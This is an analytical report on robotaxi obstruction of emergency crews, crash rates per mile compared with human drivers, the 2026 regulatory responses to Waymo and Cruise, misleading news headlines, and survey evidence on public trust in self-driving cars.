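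Dividing by miles is easier but brings other problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from the AI Incident Database by self-driving miles in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. According to the paper, however, the incidents come from several jurisdictions while the miles come only from California, and the database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

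Better trip counts are now available for calculating incident rates. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. If its cars obstructed a crew once in every 100,000 rides, there would be about 15 obstructions a month. The headlines "Waymo cars obstruct crews 15 times a month" and "99.999% of Waymo rides obstruct nobody" would then both be true, but readers couldn't learn from either how human drivers compare.

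The count is still the right number for some purposes. If a fleet doubles its mileage and cuts its obstructions per mile by a quarter, crews will meet 50% more obstructions. A fire chief has to plan for that increase even though the rate has fallen.

### NHTSA's "clear pattern"

Nearly three years later, federal regulators made the same kind of claim as Peskin. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote that in recent months it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. It cited cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases", the industry's term for unusual situations that software may not handle.

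The agency did not name any company or give the number of incidents, their rate or a comparison with human drivers. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car. One of them was a police officer responding to a mass shooting. In June, another officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

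Six cases are enough to show that the problem recurs, and a regulator can demand a repair without knowing the rate. If a car's software can't recognise a flare, the fault is worth fixing however often human drivers ignore flares. But the letter would be weak evidence for a headline that robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more than human drivers do.

NHTSA asked developers to make the problem a priority and planned meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. TNW's full headline said the agency wanted the interference fixed "by end of July", a much tougher demand than the one in the letter. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a lawyer's summary of that summer's policy, describes the letter as a call to action with no binding rule or performance standard. On 30 July the agency opened a public docket for new guidance on emergency crews and other subjects. As part of the same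 package, it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

In November Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars because they did not always stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the end of the month the company was still working on a remedy. It is not clear whether the July letter prompted the recall.

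A second recall of the same cars concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and a car that tried to pass Highway Patrol officers while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway trips elsewhere too. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that NHTSA was also looking into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behaved around school buses.

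### New rules in Texas, California and San Francisco

States and cities moved at the same time, mostly by requiring companies to respond faster when a car gets stuck.

| Measure | Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Texas regulations | Announced by June 2026 | Licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets |
| California's existing law | In force since 1 July 2026 | A dedicated telephone line for emergency crews |
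| California's Senate Bill 1246 | Signed 30 September 2026; takes effect July 2028 | Local technicians, remote shutdown or movement by officials, quarterly reports on response times, fines |
| San Francisco's proposed fee | City attorney drafting it in July 2026 | Companies repay the city's costs when a car impedes a response or causes a false emergency report |
| Mullin's bill in Congress | Introduced July 2026 | A hotline answered within 30 seconds, and cars out of a closed area within two minutes of a notice |

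The Texas rules came after robotaxis had blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that Mullin announced his bill at a San Francisco fire station after a summer in which Waymo cars had stalled and needed towing, most notoriously on the Fourth of July.

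Senate Bill 1246 fills a gap because companies previously had no duty to send anyone when a car caused an obstruction, as Conklin (2026) noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* on behalf of the California cities that supported the bill. Its largest fine, up to $10,000 per vehicle, applies only if the car blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*.

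The headline *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) leaves out the 30-minute threshold, which appears in the summary beneath it. The Cruise car in front of the ambulance in 2023 stood still for a little over six minutes, so it would not have qualified for a fine. The bill's quarterly reports may matter more in the long run, since they will record response times. They could still miss an obstruction that ends before anyone asks the company for help, as most short ones probably do.

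### Crashes per mile

Crash data are much better, and they favour Waymo. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

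Companies must report even a scratch, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. According to the abstract of *Rise of the machines*, they read each account of a driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated cars, including cars with a safety driver, clearly or possibly met that standard. A headline that compared all of these crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers would make the automated cars look several times worse than they are.

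Waymo publishes a larger comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and lets others download the data. The main uncertainty is in the human injury rate, which Waymo raises because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be roughly three quarters lower.

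Peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers is consistent with this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of their papers, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The size of the advantage depends on what researchers count. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo's page gives 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the streets where its cars drive most. The claim "safer than human drivers" is well supported for injury crashes on city streets, but a single percentage implies more precision than the data have. Waymo's human figures also leave out freeways, so Rivers's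 article makes an uneven comparison when it sets the 95% figure against cars that entered closed freeway lanes.

All of this concerns Waymo. It can't show how safe Cruise's cars were in 2023.

### How a safe fleet can still block ambulances

A car that blocks an ambulance without touching it does not count toward a crash rate. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing hit the Waymo, because police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too. The August 2023 ambulance case would therefore not have changed Cruise's crash rate, even if somebody had proved that the delay killed Sammy Davis.

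The cars stop in unclear situations, which can also improve their crash record while making obstruction worse. Elias told ABC7 San Francisco that fire engines had ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. Detecting the siren was the right first step, but a human driver would probably have reversed or squeezed towards the kerb.

Emergency scenes also make up very little of ordinary driving. If one mile in 10,000 takes a car past such a scene, a fleet could mishandle every scene and still do well on 99.99% of its miles. At these scenes, a car may need to understand an officer's wave or drive the wrong way up a closed street, skills it can rarely learn from ordinary driving. Failures can also happen in clusters. On July 4, 2026, several Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday traffic and had to wait for tow trucks.

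Which record matters more depends on how much harm each kind of event does. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death than its cars did over the same distance. On the French figures for injured patients, a thousand delays of 90 seconds, each to a patient with a 50% chance of survival, would lead to one or two more deaths. Short delays would have to be extremely common to cancel out the benefit. But that estimate doesn't cover a blocked fire engine or a police officer who has to leave a shooting to move a car, and some delays last far longer than 90 seconds. Fewer crashes also don't justify the delays, since a company can teach its cars to clear a lane without making them worse at avoiding collisions.

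Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, welcomed the IIHS study as a reason to judge the cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by one viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported. That is good advice about crashes, but no such data exist for obstructed ambulances. Until companies have to publish better data, anyone worried about obstructed ambulances has to rely on flawed incident reports.

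### Headlines about Waymo in 2026

In October the news site Infobae ran a headline saying that Waymo had tripled its robotaxi crashes in Los Angeles (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). The article's summary added that the fleet had grown, the rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor. Both can be true, because if crashes triple while miles quadruple, the rate falls by a quarter. But a reader who saw only that crashes had tripled would think the cars had become more dangerous. "Waymo crashes triple in Los Angeles as fleet grows; rate per mile falls" would have given both facts in 13 words.

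Other headlines used a rate and were still misleading. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but warned that the sample there was relatively small. Two motoring sites ended their headlines with this result. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* applied it to the whole state, while CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) more accurately named only the city.

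A small sample makes such a figure nearly meaningless. If the cars had driven a million miles in Austin and crashed four times, about the rate for human drivers across the study, one fewer crash would have changed "4% higher" to "22% lower". According to Waymo's own page, which covered 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, its injury crash rate there is 84% below the human rate.

A headline can also make one company's record look like the whole industry's. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) names Waymo for the recall but makes the ban sound as if it covered every robotaxi, when the DMV had restricted only Waymo. The Associated Press named the company in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The full headline continued "saying they pose an 'imminent hazard'", which attributed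 the judgement to California.

The ABC7 story about San Francisco's proposed fee had the opposite problem, because it included a company that no longer ran robotaxis. The headline on the page said that the city "may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies" without naming any, but the title stored for browsers and search engines added "including Cruise and Waymo", as did the web address. This was in July 2026, and General Motors had ended Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. The article mentions Cruise's 2023 expansion and its collision with a fire truck that year, but not that the company had since stopped. Someone who found the story through a search could have believed that Cruise's cars were still blocking fire engines in San Francisco.

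## What headlines do to public trust

Misleading headlines about robotaxis could make people less willing to ride in them or allow them in their city. It is hard to tell whether they do, because surveys measure several attitudes that reporters lump together as "trust", and each can change for reasons other than news coverage.

### What counts as trust

Trusting a self-driving car means being willing to depend on it, without being able to control it, because you expect it to drive well. In their 2026 paper on cars that break traffic rules, Zhang and colleagues adopt a similar definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to somebody else's actions.

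*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use "trust", "attitude" and "acceptance" interchangeably. The review reserves "acceptance" for the willingness to use a technology and treats trust as an influence on that willingness. Whether people ride in robotaxis may not show how much they trust them, because a rider may have no other way home and someone who trusts the cars may still prefer to drive.

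Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Support for regulation is compatible with trust in the technology, since people may trust airliners partly because regulators inspect them.

The public's opinion of a company and its willingness to use the company's service can also move in opposite directions. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it. One possible reason is that Waymo had expanded to more cities, so more people had the choice.

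### How much Americans trust self-driving cars

Most Americans are wary of self-driving cars, but the figures depend heavily on the question asked. The table compares a survey by AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, with three from 2026. The AAA figures come from Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* and My Central Oregon's *AAA*. The others come from Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

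| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, January 2025 | 888 US drivers | Whether they trust, fear or are unsure about self-driving vehicles | 13% trust, 61% afraid, 26% unsure |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | How comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala, February and March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | How comfortable they would feel riding alone in an autonomous vehicle | 24.7% somewhat or very |
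| The same | The same | Whether they trust AI transport systems | About 20% agree |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 US adult citizens | How enthusiastic they are about the development of driverless cars | 11% very, 21% somewhat, 24% not very, 37% not at all |

Pew's figure rises from 7% to 23% when the "somewhat comfortable" group is included, which brings it close to Batur and Pendyala's 24.7%. An editor looking for a single figure for how many Americans favour the cars could choose one as low as 7% or as high as 32%. Batur and Pendyala also found that 74% wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Many people who did not say they trusted the technology therefore wanted oversight, which does not imply that they wanted a ban.

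AAA repeats its survey every year. AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* reports that 14% of respondents trusted the cars in 2021, and that earlier results are not comparable because the method changed. The figures for 2022 to 2024 below come from Motor1, except the 2023 "unsure" figure, which is 100% minus the other two.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
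| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. If the earlier ones were about as precise, a year-to-year change in fear of less than about six points could be due to chance. Only the jump between 2022 and 2023 is clearly larger than that. The rise in trust from 9% to 13% is borderline, though *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) also suggests that Americans may be warming to the cars.

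The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a separate series of surveys that goes back further, with about 2,000 people surveyed each summer. Participants watched a video about the levels of automation, and the analysis covers licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises. At Level 4, it drives itself under some conditions, and at Level 5, it does so anywhere at any time.

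The foundation asked how much people would trust a vehicle at each level "in avoiding a crash". Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully self-driving taxis, buses and private cars also fell, but comfort with self-driving trains rose, so the decline didn't extend to all automation. The question about taxis specified Level 5, which means driving anywhere at any time. No robotaxi does that yet, so some of the discomfort may have been with a hypothetical vehicle rather than existing robotaxis.

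Among 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period, the share who would be most comfortable owning a Level 4 or 5 car fell from about 34% to 25%. These drivers do not represent the whole country, and the foundation found no significant trend in that preference across the full surveys.

### Riders and non-riders

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Riding may well reassure people, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to try it.

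Pew's percentages show how strong that second effect could be. Of all adults, 7% were comfortable and 5% had taken a ride, with about 2% in both groups. Nearly three in ten comfortable people had therefore ridden, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Either explanation could produce that pattern. To separate them, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after their first ride.

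Few people ride in robotaxis, even where the cars are common. The USC Schaeffer Center reported in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most doubted its safety. So most people's idea of a robotaxi must come from seeing one in the street, from friends or from the news.

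### Experiments with good and bad news

In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) randomly divided 105 American drivers into two groups. One group read that self-driving cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. The other read that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that self-driving cars could remove it. Afterwards, the two groups' trust in self-driving cars did not differ significantly.

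The first group then watched a video of a self-driving car failing to detect an overturned lorry and crashing. The second watched eight clips of self-driving cars handling dangerous situations well. This time the second group reported clearly more trust. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the successes would report more trust than one who saw the crash about 73% of the time. Those who saw the crash also expected to feel more afraid, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for those who saw the successes.

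The researchers used a different questionnaire each time, which makes it hard to conclude that video changes people's minds while statistics don't. The second questionnaire measured trust in a particular situation, which people will naturally rate lower just after watching a car crash. The participants who saw the video had also read the discouraging statistics, so the video may not account for the whole difference. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment would often have missed an effect of the text smaller than half a standard deviation.

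These results don't show whether a headline about a death would act more like a crash statistic or a video. The stories in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are closer to news reports. Participants reported trusting a self-driving car less than a person who did the same illegal thing. A story could also raise or lower general acceptance of self-driving cars, depending on how it ended, so one bad outcome may affect people's view of the whole technology. But participants answered during the experiment, so the change may not have lasted.

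### Surveys before and after a crash

In May 2018 AAA reported that 73% of American drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in its previous survey, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Between the two surveys, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A year later Greg Brannon of AAA said that media reports about high-profile accidents had driven fears back up (Michigan Public, 2019).

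News of Herzberg's death is a plausible cause of the rise in fear, since hardly anybody could have learned of it any other way. But AAA had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about it, and other events may also have raised fear. Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla driver using the car's driver-assistance software was killed in California, and Uber's suspension of its tests may have alarmed people in itself. Even if the coverage did raise fear, the car had killed somebody. The rise would then show that people respond to bad news, which can be sensible, and would be little evidence about the effect of misleading headlines.

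AAA's surveys allow a rough test of whether the ambulance story made people more afraid of self-driving cars. On 6 April 2023, almost five months before Forbes broke the story, ITS Digest's *AAA* (2023) reported that the share of Americans who were afraid had risen from 55% to 68%. AAA carried out its next survey in January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Ensure Consistency in the Performance and Naming of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024). By then Americans had had the chance to read about the ambulance, the woman dragged in October and the suspension of Cruise's permits, but the share who were afraid was 66%, slightly lower than before.

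Carey reported this result in *AAA* under a line about how recent incidents "strike safety concerns among the public". Most drivers were afraid, but they had been just as afraid before those incidents.

The ambulance headlines may still have had an effect that AAA could not detect. Suppose one driver in five saw the story and one in ten of those became afraid because of it. The share of drivers nationwide who were afraid would rise by two percentage points, well within the margin of error. The effect could also have faded by January, or been much stronger in San Francisco than elsewhere. Only 9% of drivers trusted the cars to begin with, so trust could not have fallen much further.

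Before-and-after comparisons can also easily mislead. If the ambulance story had appeared a year earlier, AAA's next survey would have shown a 13-point rise in fear, and the story would have looked like the cause.

AutoVision News quotes Brannon as saying that the decline in trust in AAA's 2023 survey was not entirely surprising, given the high-profile crashes involving drivers who relied too much on existing technology. That technology is Level 2 driver assistance. But the AAA Foundation found that trust in Level 2 rose between 2019 and 2025. If bad publicity were the main influence, trust should have fallen. Drivers can try Level 2 for themselves, and their own experience may influence their trust more than the news does.

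The foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxi incidents, such as passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes, may have raised doubts about higher levels of automation. This is reasonable, but the foundation did not ask survey respondents what news they had seen.

Social media posts are quicker to collect than surveys, but a crash changes who is posting. Suppose people write 100 posts a day about self-driving cars, 20 of them hostile, and after a crash they write 1,000, 500 of them hostile. The hostile share has risen from 20% to 50%, but the additional hostile posts could all have come from people who already disliked the cars and now had a reason to say so. To tell whether opinions had changed, a researcher would need to follow the same accounts over time, and even then would learn nothing about people who never post.

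### Why a rare event can seem common

The usual explanation for how news affects fear is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Applied to robotaxis, it works like this:

- Robotaxis are new, so journalists cover incidents that they would ignore if a human had been driving.
- A story with a death or a striking video is easy to remember.
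- Uneventful rides don't make the news, so most people have no memory of one.
- When somebody asks how safe the cars are, people think of the story and overestimate the danger.

Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, gives the example of the first American to die in a car using driver-assistance software, in 2016. Every major US news organisation covered that death, while none of the roughly 40,000 other road deaths that year received nearly as much attention. Kahl, who summarises an earlier paper by Shariff and colleagues, adds that risks seem larger when they provoke strong emotions, and that people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes a similar mistake.

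Psychologists have studied the heuristic since the 1970s, but the evidence that it explains distrust of self-driving cars is indirect. The response to Avetisian and colleagues' crash video is consistent with the heuristic, as is the greater comfort of people who can remember ordinary rides. Both results have other explanations, as described above. The surveys described here did not include a direct test, which would ask people how many ambulances they think robotaxis block in a million rides and check whether those who remember the San Francisco story give higher estimates.

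It can also be reasonable to become more cautious after a single failure. Someone who knows nothing about robotaxis learns something from it, particularly since the cars in a fleet share their software. That person should relax again after seeing good data on how rare such failures are. If the availability heuristic is at work instead, the data may make little difference, because the story is still easier to remember than the data.

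### Did the coverage lead to the cut in Cruise's fleet?

The order of events in 2023 rules out Friedman's claim that press coverage of Sammy Davis's death led to the partial pause in Cruise's expansion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | A bus fatally injures Davis, and a paramedic reports the delay to the ambulance the next day. |
| 17 August | A Cruise car and a fire truck collide at an intersection. |
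| 18 August | The DMV asks Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agrees. |
| 31 August | Forbes publishes the first story about the ambulance. |
| Early September | Protesters against Cruise cite the ambulance case. |
| 12 September | The city announces that a bus struck Davis. |

The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, from about 300 cars to 150 at night and from about 100 to 50 by day. The collision with the fire truck is a much more likely reason for the request than the ambulance case. It happened the day before and involved the danger the fire chief had been warning about, a robotaxi in the path of an emergency vehicle. The two sides disagreed about who was at fault, but the DMV didn't need to settle that before asking for fewer cars.

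The timing doesn't prove that the collision was the only reason. Ten Cruise cars had stalled in North Beach soon after the CPUC's vote, and the DMV may have had those in mind too. Someone in the fire department could also have told the DMV about the ambulance privately, since the paramedic's report was three days old by then. In that case, the report would have influenced the DMV rather than any headline.

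A more modest claim is that the coverage strengthened existing opposition. Protesters cited the case in early September, which is consistent with this. But the expansion had many opponents before the ambulance was delayed, and opponents naturally cite the latest example. Better evidence would be protesters who had supported the cars or had no opinion, and who said they joined because of the ambulance.

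Vandalism is even harder to trace to a headline. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car. The ambulance story was five months old and about a different company, and no public evidence links it to the attack.

### Trust that matches performance

Avetisian and colleagues describe the aim as calibrating trust, which means trusting a system about as much as its performance deserves. People miss out on a useful system when they trust it too little and use it in ways it can't handle when they trust it too much.

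People who trust robotaxis too little may stay in cars with human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile on city streets than Waymo does. A headline implying that a robotaxi killed a man tends to reduce that trust.

Some people also seem to trust self-driving cars too much. AutoVision News reported that four in ten participants in AAA's 2024 survey believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep, although no such car was on sale. Anyone who acted on that belief in a Level 2 car could be killed. About one in four of the Americans whom Batur and Pendyala surveyed said they would step out in front of a self-driving car more readily than in front of one with a human driver, because they expect its programming to make it stop. That expectation may be reasonable for some cars, but no car can stop instantly.

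Companies can encourage excessive trust, as Cruise did in October 2023 when it told reporters that its car had come to a complete stop. Missing data can have the same effect even when no one says anything false. When companies don't have to report that their cars have delayed an ambulance, the public sees a record that looks better than the cars' actual performance.

Trust also has to be specific to match how the cars actually perform. A person can reasonably expect a safe ride from Waymo without expecting the car to get out of an ambulance's way. A survey about "self-driving vehicles" in general can't separate these two expectations. Researchers would learn more by asking people how often they think a particular company's cars injure someone or block an emergency crew, and comparing the answers with measured rates where those exist.

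Some advice on public trust ignores how well the cars perform. Kahl repeats a proposal from Shariff and colleagues for "fear placebos", which are cheap, highly visible concessions that calm the public without burdening manufacturers. If a placebo works, people trust the cars more even though the cars are no safer. That would bring trust closer to the cars' actual safety only if people had trusted them too little, and it could backfire if people found out the concessions were placebos.

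The same researchers give much better advice when they tell companies not to promise infallibility and to prepare people for accidents. If Cruise had told the public before August 2023 how often its cars stopped in front of emergency vehicles, and for how long, readers of the ambulance headlines could have compared the incident with that record.
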